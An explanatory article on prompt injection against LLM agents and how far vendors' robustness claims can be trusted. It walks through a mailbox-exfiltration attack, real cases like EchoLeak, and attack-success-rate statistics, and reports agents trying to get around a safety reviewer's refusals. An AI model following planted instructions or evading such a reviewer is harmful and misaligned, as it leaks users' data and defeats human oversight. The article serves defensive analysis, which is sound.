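# Can vendors' safety claims for LLM systems be trusted when models are harder to trick but not secure by design?

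## What is prompt injection, and how does it lead to stolen data?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and continues it, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker places instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need a password or direct access to the victim's computer, and often needs only the victim's email address.

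The software developer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 with *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a passage, instead obeyed an order inside it. Willison (2025) later credited the term to a social media user who had coined it four months before his post. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its maker has forbidden. In the prompt injections that matter for data theft, the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

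Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, were the first to describe that second situation, which they called "indirect prompt injection". They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and their own test applications, and foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, hold personal data and can send email. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority, because whoever writes a web page is entitled to decide what it contains but not what a reader's software does next.

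### How a stranger's text reaches the model

A model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one. The developer of an email assistant, for example, writes standing instructions telling it to be brief and listing the tools it may use. The user types a request, and the software then fetches some emails. A person would see that these three kinds of text come from different people, but the software joins them into one sequence of tokens before the model processes any of it.

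Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a software library for running such models, explains that the developer supplies a list of messages, each labelled with its role. The library converts the list into tokens, usually with special markers that show where a message begins and who is speaking. OpenAI's guide to the format of its gpt-oss models gives an example that includes a tool. The developer's instructions, the user's question about the weather, the model's own reasoning and the weather service's answer follow one another in a single string, which the model then continues.

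The markers have some effect. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks the developer's above the user's, and tool output, such as a fetched email, comes last. But the model follows this order because of its training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. The developer also cannot stop the email from influencing the output altogether, because the assistant could not then summarise it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, which may help explain why defences fail against new attacks.

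A chatbot that misreads a text gives a bad answer. The same mistake can do more harm in an agent, an LLM connected to tools, because its output can trigger actions such as sending mail, fetching pages or running code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only writes a structured request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out, and the result is added to the conversation. In its basic form, the request is text that names a tool and its inputs. It looks the same whether the model was following instructions from the user or instructions in an email, so code that simply executes requests will execute either one.

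### A theft, step by step

Suppose the mail assistant can search the user's mailbox and read and send messages. Every morning the user asks it to summarize new mail.

A stranger sends an email overnight. Most of it looks like routine business, but part of it contains instructions for the assistant to collect messages on some private subject and send them to an outside address. Nothing has happened yet, and the email is just sitting in the inbox.

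In the morning, the user asks for the summary. The assistant fetches the new mail, which puts the stranger's text in the same sequence as the user's request. What happens next depends on the model. If it only reports on the text, the user learns that a stranger has sent an odd message, and the attack fails. If it follows the text, it writes a request to search the mailbox for, say, bank statements. The mail server allows the search because the assistant works under the user's own login. The statements are added to the sequence, and the model writes another request to send them out. The user reads a summary of the morning's mail and may notice nothing.

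Very similar flaws have appeared in commercial products. Willison noted in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that in January 2026 a single untrusted email could make the mail product Superhuman AI send an attacker the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. The attack took effect when the user asked for a summary of recent messages. The product's protection, a list of approved web domains, failed because it was too broad. Superhuman issued a fix.

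The best-documented case is a year older. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. One email could expose internal data without the user clicking on anything. Copilot had a classifier (a separate model that flags suspicious content), a filter on links in its answers and a restriction on which sites its display could contact, but the researchers got past all three. Microsoft repaired the flaw in May 2025, before the public heard of it, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft nonetheless rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. It also points out that every component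 in such a chain can look legitimate on its own. Receiving an email is normal, and so is looking up a document the user has the right to see.

Vendors closed both flaws, and neither shows how often criminals succeed, but there is evidence that they are trying. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (7 October 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, whose emails carried a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. In that sample, the instructions were probably meant to make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent, which is not yet data theft. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was.

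### The lethal trifecta

The theft from the mailbox needed three things, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the combination its name. The agent had access to private data. It had exposure to untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written. And it had a way to send data out. Take away any one and the theft fails:

- Without access to the rest of the mailbox, the stranger's email may still take control of the assistant, but there is nothing for it to steal.
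- Without any content from outsiders, the attacker has nowhere to put the instructions.
- Without a way to send data out, the model may be completely fooled and may dutifully gather the bank statements, which then go no further than the user's own screen.

None of these remedies depends on the model being hard to trick. This makes the trifecta useful for judging safety claims, because it directs attention to what the system can do after the model has failed.

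The remedies can make a product less useful. A mail assistant that can't read mail from outsiders, for example, is of little use. Willison considers the outgoing path by far the easiest of the three conditions to restrict without ruining the product. He welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that reached ordinary accounts in June 2026 and limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI warns that injected instructions can still reach the model in that mode and distort its answers. Removing one condition stops data theft, but a tricked assistant can still give a false summary, or delete mail if it has a tool for that.

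It is also easy to overlook ways for data to leave a system. Willison notes that data can reach an outsider when an image loads or the user clicks a link. In the EchoLeak case, Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral mention, but data could still leave through the way the application displayed the answer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which the outgoing request came from the service's own infrastructure, so monitoring on a customer's computers might never detect it.

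### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and many security professionals understand the newer attack by analogy with the older one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks they shouldn't. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, made the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

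Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A careless website asks for a visitor's name and pastes whatever the visitor types into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program fixes the command in advance, with a blank for the name, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that blank. The database never interprets that text as a command.

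The cure for SQL injection worked, but for years many developers did not use it. Malwarebytes dates the first documented SQL injection to 1998 and observes that such attacks still occurred 27 years later. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of the 2010s.

David C argues that LLMs lack this remedy because they have no equivalent of the blank. Inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", a prediction from all the text so far. Vendors can train a model to give less weight to instructions in fetched content, mark that content as data or run a detector over it. In his view, all these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

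He instead compares an LLM to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that an outsider with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can normally repair such a program, but he says an LLM is "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain the use of every tool the model can call, and should rely mostly on fixed rules outside the model to limit its actions. One rule he finds attractive is to reduce an LLM's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While reading a stranger's email, our mail assistant could then do only what the stranger could, so it could not search the mailbox. The Record reported that the rule's proponent conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". In later guidance, the NCSC and its Five Eyes partners also warned against excessively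 broad access to systems, data and tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

The argument convincingly shows that if nothing inside the model enforces the boundary between instructions and data, good test results can't guarantee that the boundary will hold for every email anyone might write. It is much less informative about how often attacks succeed. A model without an enforced boundary could fail on half of all attacks or on one in a million, and only measurement can show which. The argument also covers only the model, so the software around it might still keep instructions and data apart. David C accordingly says only that there is "a good chance" that a full fix will never come, and he advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

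### What a safety claim can be about

When vendors make safety claims, it matters whether they are describing a model or a product that combines a model with safeguards. In July 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet", in a remark that Willison collected. A few weeks later Anthropic made a claim about a product, its coding agent Claude Code. It reported that none of 720 attack attempts had succeeded against Claude Code running any of three recent models in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions before they run.

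A customer depends on the deployment, which is the product as one organisation has set it up, with its own mailboxes, permissions and add-on tools. Willison writes that once users start combining tools themselves, the vendors can do nothing to protect them. That may be too strong for a product that restricts which tools a user can add, but he is right that a test of the product doesn't cover a tool the testers never saw. A deployment can also use an easily fooled model and still leak nothing, if it has no way to send data out.

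Safety claims can also be either measured rates or guarantees. A measured rate describes what happened in a particular test, such as 3 successes in 1,000 attempts. A guarantee covers every input an attacker could supply, provided that stated assumptions are true. For the mail assistant, one guarantee might be that no mailbox content reaches a recipient the user has not approved, whatever any email contains. This assumes that the sending tool is the only way for data to leave and that it checks every recipient. Even a measured success rate of zero is not a guarantee. When Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his assistant by email, about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison took this as a sign that the labs' training was working, but he still would not rely on it where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might succeed.

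A model that resists 99% of prompt injections is a real improvement on one that resists 90%, and it will deter most attackers. But someone who tries a thousand different injections can expect about ten to work, and attackers choose which ones to try. If the system's design removes the route an attack needs, the number and quality of the attempts make no difference. This protection assumes that no other route exists and that nobody adds one later, which a customer may do without noticing by connecting one more tool to the assistant.

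## How do vendors make models harder to trick, and what do they claim for it?

Vendors train the model to ignore instructions in the content it fetches, and they add classifiers that inspect what the model reads or what it is about to do. Both measures have made attacks fail more often. Vendors' claims about the improvement range from careful percentages to statements that come close to saying the problem is solved.

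### Rewarding the model for ignoring planted instructions

The main training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In a November 2025 post about Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude models operate a web browser, Anthropic described how it uses this method against prompt injection. The company shows the model simulated web content containing injections during training, and rewards it when it recognises the planted instructions and refuses to follow them, even if they look authoritative or urgent.

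Each reward slightly changes the numbers inside the model that determine its output. After many rounds, the model becomes more likely to refuse than comply when it encounters text like that in the simulations, and perhaps also when the text is rather different. Anthropic tested the result with an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work, making 100 attempts per test environment. Without other protections, 13.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, so this training may not explain the whole drop.

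Training of this kind can't guarantee that a model will always refuse, even if it usually does. The rewards cover only attacks that people or programs simulated, and the training doesn't give the model an enforced boundary between instructions and data.

### Classifiers for what comes in and what goes out

Anthropic also scans all untrusted content that reaches Claude in the browser. Its classifiers look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and when they detect one, the system adjusts Claude's behaviour. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* describes a similar defence, in which the app may warn the user, answer without the suspicious part or refuse to use any of the content. With such a defence, our mail assistant might leave the stranger's email out of the morning's summary.

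How much this helps depends heavily on the classifier, so "with safeguards" can describe very different levels of protection. In the Chrome tests, the safeguards from the extension's first preview lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. The improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%, stopping more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Other classifiers check the agent's actions instead of the email. Anthropic has one that screens its coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the new model, describes a similar check called Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex. A second model examines certain commands that would run outside a restricted area. If it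 judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to attempt anything similar.

OpenAI tested what agents do after such a refusal. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command. In 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around a refusal. The test measured whether agents obey, not whether they resist attackers, but an attacker who controls an agent would presumably want it to look for the same gaps.

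Once the classifier decides to block an action, the block is firm, but the classifier can misjudge which actions to block. Sending bank statements to an accountant and sending them to a thief differ only in the address, so the classifier's decision depends on a guess about which one the user wanted. Checking the address against a fixed list of approved ones requires no such guess.

Several classifiers together do better than one, though perhaps by less than it seems. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a product mode with one classifier on incoming data and another on outgoing actions, and notes that an attacker must beat both. If each misses one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred will get past both. But an attacker who knows about both will look for attacks that fool both, and the one-in-a-hundred figure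 then no longer holds.

Vendors also have agents ask the user before they do anything consequential, such as sending an email. OpenAI gives Astra the rule about when to ask as an instruction, so the rule works only if the model follows it. OpenAI tested Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. The rule lowered the overall rate of harmful outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%, but data theft didn't improve (4.3% without the rule and 4.5% with it). OpenAI made these tasks deliberately hard, so we can infer little about ordinary use from these rates.

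### OpenAI's automated attacker

Atlas is a web browser with ChatGPT built in. In its agent mode, ChatGPT clicks and types on the user's behalf, on sites where the user may already have logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for attacks on this agent and trains against them:

1. An attacker, which is itself an LLM, writes a candidate injection.
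2. A simulator works out how the Atlas agent would behave if it met that injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning rewards it for success, so it gets better at the job.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacks, giving priority to those that currently work.
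5. Engineers use the same records to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The new version goes out to users, and the search begins again.

In one attack the system found, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instructions as genuine and sent the letter.

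OpenAI argues that its automated attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI also reports that the attacker found strategies its human testers had missed. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. The two companies tested different agents with different tools, so both may be right, in which case a search that relies only on people or only on programs will miss some attacks.

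Google's security team told IT Brief New Zealand that an internal team "constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways", and Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a framework for automating such attacks.

The method can fix only the weaknesses that the attacker finds. When the attacker stops finding attacks, the agent may have become very robust, or the attacker may be failing to find attacks that still work. OpenAI concedes in the Atlas post that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

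Results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the gains carry over only partly to other kinds of attackers. OpenAI trained Astra with GPT-Red, a descendant of this approach, and tested it with GPT-Red's automated evaluations. Indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for the previous model, about an eighteenfold improvement. OpenAI also had an outside firm, Gray Swan, test both models with attacks from the firm's public contests. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, roughly a threefold improvement. The tests count successes differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model will probably do best against the kind of attacker it trained with, and a criminal is more likely to resemble Gray Swan's contestants than GPT-Red.

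### What the vendors admit and what they publish

Vendors admit more openly than their critics sometimes suggest that they have not solved the problem. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 set a new standard in robustness, but that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and no browser agent is immune. A month later, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Google DeepMind expects robustness to require defences at every layer, from the model down to the hardware it runs on, according to The Hacker News (2025).

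Microsoft's public account is mostly a list of methods. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the company hardens the standing instructions it gives its models, isolates untrusted text with a technique called spotlighting, and offers a detection product called Prompt Shields. Buyers can't tell from this list how often the methods work.

The figures other vendors publish are hard to compare. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures and found that no two matched. The table's entries come from that comparison, except those for GPT-6 Astra, which come from OpenAI's system card.

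| Product | Published result | What the vendor tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them (extended reasoning on) | Attacks by professional testers in 129 browser environments, ten tries in each |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Robustness score of 0.963 (higher is better) | Known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services |
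| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and tool use |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Stronger resistance claimed, no rate | No injection test published |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | Success rate cut from 17.6% to 1.75% | 97 tasks from a public benchmark, AgentDojo |

Anthropic's 31.5% is the worst-looking number, but it comes from one of the most demanding tests. Meta's figures describe a set of guardrails that developers can put around a model, so they don't show how robust any Meta model is. OpenAI's disclosure has improved since VentureBeat complained that the company tested only one type of access, with attacks it already knew. Astra's card adds an outside tester, several kinds of task and repeated attempts.

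In February 2026, VentureBeat wrote that Google's Gemini 3 model card gave improvements relative to earlier models but no absolute success rates. In a later comparison, it found only a claim of increased resistance "with no number attached". By either account, a buyer could not have gotten a failure rate from the card.

Google had described the previous generation in a similar way. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (May 2025) introduced Gemini 2.5 as the company's "most secure model family to date". The team said that automated attacks had helped to "significantly increase" its protection rate, which could mean a rise from 20% to 50% or from 90% to 99%. The summary gives no figure, but Google published a white paper alongside the announcement, and the omission doesn't show that the company is hiding one.

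### Five kinds of claim

Nearly all vendor claims about prompt injection fall into five types, each of which needs different evidence. A vendor may claim that a model is better than the last one, that attacks on it succeed at a stated rate, that it beats a rival, that it does better than a human would, or that a particular harm cannot happen.

Vendors most often claim that the new model is better than the old one. This comparison is valid only if both models faced the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards, and the new model had no advantage from training on those attacks. The claim also tends to hold only for some tasks. Anthropic acknowledged in its card that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 at coding, and OpenAI's score for connectors fell from 0.998 to 0.963 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models do too well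 on it for the results to be informative. That is a sensible reason, but retiring the test leaves readers without a continuous record.

An absolute rate is more useful if the test resembles the customer's deployment. Anthropic's 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8 applies to its own browser products with every safeguard running. VentureBeat notes that developers who buy the same model through Anthropic's API don't get those safeguards, so they shouldn't rely on that number. The rate also depends on the type of task. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, but when it operated a graphical desktop without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

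The same model can fare differently in different products. Anthropic had measured a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in Chrome, but that figure did not cover Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent. In January 2026, days after Cowork launched, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted file could make the agent, running Opus 4.5, send a user's confidential files to an attacker. The restriction on outgoing traffic failed because it allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which the attacker could also use.

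To show that its model beats a rival's, a vendor has to run both on the same test, with each set up as its maker would set it up. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's comparison on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, ten times the rate for Opus 5. OpenAI's own card gives Sol 27.0% on a Gray Swan benchmark, also within 15 attempts. The two companies may have used different attacks or settings. Because Sol's results differ by seven percentage points between the two cards, comparing Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 with OpenAI's figure for Astra would not reliably show which model is harder to trick.

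Beating a rival may also mean very little. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. It was the best of the group, with some competitors' rates as high as 92%, but a persistent attacker would still probably have succeeded.

OpenAI comes closest to claiming that an agent is better than a human. It wants people to trust a ChatGPT agent with their browser as they would trust "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". This is a goal, and the Atlas post doesn't measure how often such a colleague falls for the same tricks. To support the claim, a vendor would have to test people and agents on the same tasks and attacks. It would also have to account for scale, because an injection that works on an agent may work on every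 copy of it, while a scam that deceives one employee may not deceive the next.

A guarantee would need more support than any other kind of claim, because the vendor must name the part of the system that enforces it and show that the guarantee's assumptions are true. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers a guarantee for its browser agent, and neither could, given how they harden their models. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a better candidate for one because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

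### Where the qualifications disappear

A vendor's most careful statements are usually in its system card, which few customers read. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. But the next sentence warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions, at least in some circumstances.

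Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the launch post published the same day as the card, describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". This changes the card's "similarly or better" to "better" and omits its warning, though the post links to the card. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* then repeated the launch claim for general readers. Developers who read Anthropic's guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, are better informed than customers who read the announcement, because the guide lists "pasted text in user messages" among the behaviours that differ from Opus 5 and need attention, which may concern the same weakness.

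OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), part of the launch material for Astra, calls the model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence in Astra's card supports this, but the overview omits the card's finding that the model still fails 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

A result of zero is especially easy to quote without its caveats. OpenAI announced in its launch post that Astra went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases" in a new test. The test measured whether the model overreached on its own, with no attacker involved. In the system card, OpenAI describes what appears to be the same test and cautions that a zero result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of such limits on 9 September, six days after the launch.

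Journalists can obscure the limits of vendors' claims or make them clear. The Decoder's headline said that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers, but the article explained that the attack success rate was zero only with extra protective software switched on. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had included that condition when he said that layered defences bring the success rate to "~0", a remark quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. CyberScoop put OpenAI's main concession in its headline, *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*.

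Anthropic calls Claude Haiku 5.5 its most resistant Haiku model so far (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*). It largely matched the company's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of these tests left out the safeguards that run in Anthropic's products, so customers with those safeguards may be better protected than the results suggest.

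The kinds of attacks a vendor pays outsiders to find are also informative. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic ran a one-week bounty for outside testers to try injecting instructions into Opus 4.8. The bounty for GPT-5.5 covered only biological risks. Paying for successful attacks gives skilled people a reason to report what the company's own tests missed, although a week is short compared with the life of a product.

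Vendors' advice to users shows how much of the risk they leave with the customer. Anthropic told Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison objected that this was unfair to people who aren't programmers, and he is surely right, since an ordinary user has little chance of recognising an attack that the vendor's own classifiers missed. OpenAI advises Atlas users to give the agent narrow instructions, though it admits this does not eliminate the risk. It also advises them to check confirmation requests carefully and to keep the agent logged out of websites whenever the task allows. The last suggestion is the best of the three because it removes one condition of the lethal trifecta, the agent's access to private data on those sites.

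## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate is the share of attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Two vendors with the same results can publish very different rates, depending on what each counts as an attack and how many tries it allows.

Suppose a tester wants to know how well our mail assistant resists prompt injection. She sets up a scenario, which fixes the user's task (summarise the new mail), the available tools and the attacker's goal (get the bank statements out). She attacks the assistant 200 times in this scenario, with a differently worded email each time. Then she does the same in 39 other scenarios, for 8,000 attempts in all.

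Her attempt-level rate is the number of successful attempts divided by 8,000. Her scenario-level rate is the share of the 40 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. She could also report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts, where k is the number of attempts she thinks a real attacker could make.

If 80 attempts succeed, the attempt-level rate is 1%, but the scenario-level rate could be anywhere from 2.5%, if all 80 successes came in one scenario, to 100%, if every scenario had two.

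### From one attempt to many

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and an 87% chance within 200.

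Attacks on LLMs rarely behave this way, because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. After 100 failures in the same scenario, the scenario is probably a hard one, and the next attempt will probably fail too. Two assistants, A and B, could both have an attempt-level rate of 1%. Each attempt on A has a 1% chance of succeeding in every scenario. Every attempt on B succeeds in one scenario out of 100, and none succeed in the others. With 200 attempts per scenario, an attacker will break about 87% of A's scenarios but 1% of B's.

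When the chance of success varies between scenarios like this, using the average rate in the formula gives an answer that is too high. An adaptive attacker, who revises the attack after each failure, can make the answer too low, because the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first.

For Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the formula slightly overestimated the success rate within 10 attempts and greatly overestimated it within 100. Starting from the 4.7% success rate on one attempt, it gives 38% and 99%, while The Decoder reported measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. These figures are now only of historical interest because Anthropic has since retired the Gray Swan benchmark they come from, after its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

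### The coding test of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, gives attempt-level and scenario-level rates side by side. For the coding test, Anthropic used Shade, an attacker built by Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. These were transferred attacks, meaning that Shade had developed them against earlier models in the same scenarios before trying them on Opus 5.

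The table gives the results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The probes are Anthropic's classifiers for incoming content.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
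| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Without safeguards, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in only 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 out of 8,000. But those successes broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%.

If every attempt had had an independent 0.56% chance of success, Shade would have broken about 67% of the scenarios, or 27 of them. It broke only 13, and the gap is far too large to be luck. The successes were clustered in those 13 scenarios, where about 1.7% of attempts succeeded, while all 5,400 attempts on the other 27 failed. The clustering is even clearer for Opus 4.8. If each attempt had had an independent 7.03% chance of success, practically every scenario would have been broken within 200 attempts, yet 17 of the 40 were not.

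This matters to customers because a deployment, with its particular tasks and tools, is more like one scenario than an average of 40. It may be safer than the 0.56% rate suggests if it resembles one of the 27 scenarios that held, but it is in more danger if it resembles one of the 13 that broke. Customers can't tell from the published rates which kind they have.

The two rates can also rank models differently. With probes on, Sonnet 5's attempt-level rate was half of Opus 5's, but Shade succeeded against Sonnet 5 in five scenarios and against Opus 5 in four. Anthropic could have called either model more robust, although the differences amount to a few attacks.

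Turning on the probes slightly lowered the share of successful attempts against Mythos 5, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The rise is more likely due to chance than to the probes, because a model's output varies from run to run and it's hard to see why a filter on incoming text would make a model easier to trick. If an attack works once in several hundred tries, one batch of 200 may contain a success and the next may not.

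The probes also helped some models much more than others. They stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but only about 9% of those that would have succeeded against Mythos 5. The probes apparently tended to miss the attacks that fooled Mythos 5. A vendor therefore can't assume that a safeguard will help the next model as much as it helped the one it was measured on.

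### Computer use and the browser

In the computer-use test, the model operated a graphical desktop. Shade again had 200 attempts per scenario, but there were only 14 scenarios. With extended thinking and no safeguards, Opus 5 had an attempt-level rate of 0.54%, almost the same as in coding.

All of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. If the 7.5% rate was steady, an attacker would have had an even chance of success by the ninth attempt. Someone who knew only the average of 0.54% would have expected that to take about 128 attempts.

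Opus models have become much harder to trick in this kind of work. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers had broken Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, and 57.1% of the time with safeguards on. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so they are probably the shares of scenarios broken in a test of the same size. If the scenarios were also the same, Anthropic cut the number broken from 11 to one in less than six months.

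But 14 scenarios is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had drawn them at random from everything customers do, one broken scenario out of 14 would be compatible with a true share of breakable scenarios anywhere from under 1% to about a third. More attempts in the same 14 scenarios would hardly narrow that range.

For the browser test, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. It kept these environments out of the model's training and chose ones in which the model would always see the attack. A program inside each environment checked whether the injection had worked. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, with at least one success in 11 of the scenarios. In those 11, more than four attempts in ten worked, so an attacker who came across one of them would not have needed many attempts.

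Auto mode uses the classifier for outgoing actions in addition to the probes. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. How much a zero success rate proves depends on the number and quality of the attacks.

Anthropic ran this test in Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on, even when the user leaves auto mode off. No Cowork user therefore gets the unprotected model, which had the 3.70% rate, and users without auto mode don't get the configuration that scored zero. Anthropic left out the setting these users have, with probes but no auto mode, because it wanted to compare the unprotected model with its safest configuration. That comparison makes sense for a researcher, but it doesn't give these users the rate for their own setting, which presumably lies between the two.

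### The Gray Swan benchmark

The tests described so far compare Anthropic's models only with one another. Anthropic compared them with other companies' models using the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan built this benchmark with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. People in a public competition looked for injections that would make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data, destroying files or moving money. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models.

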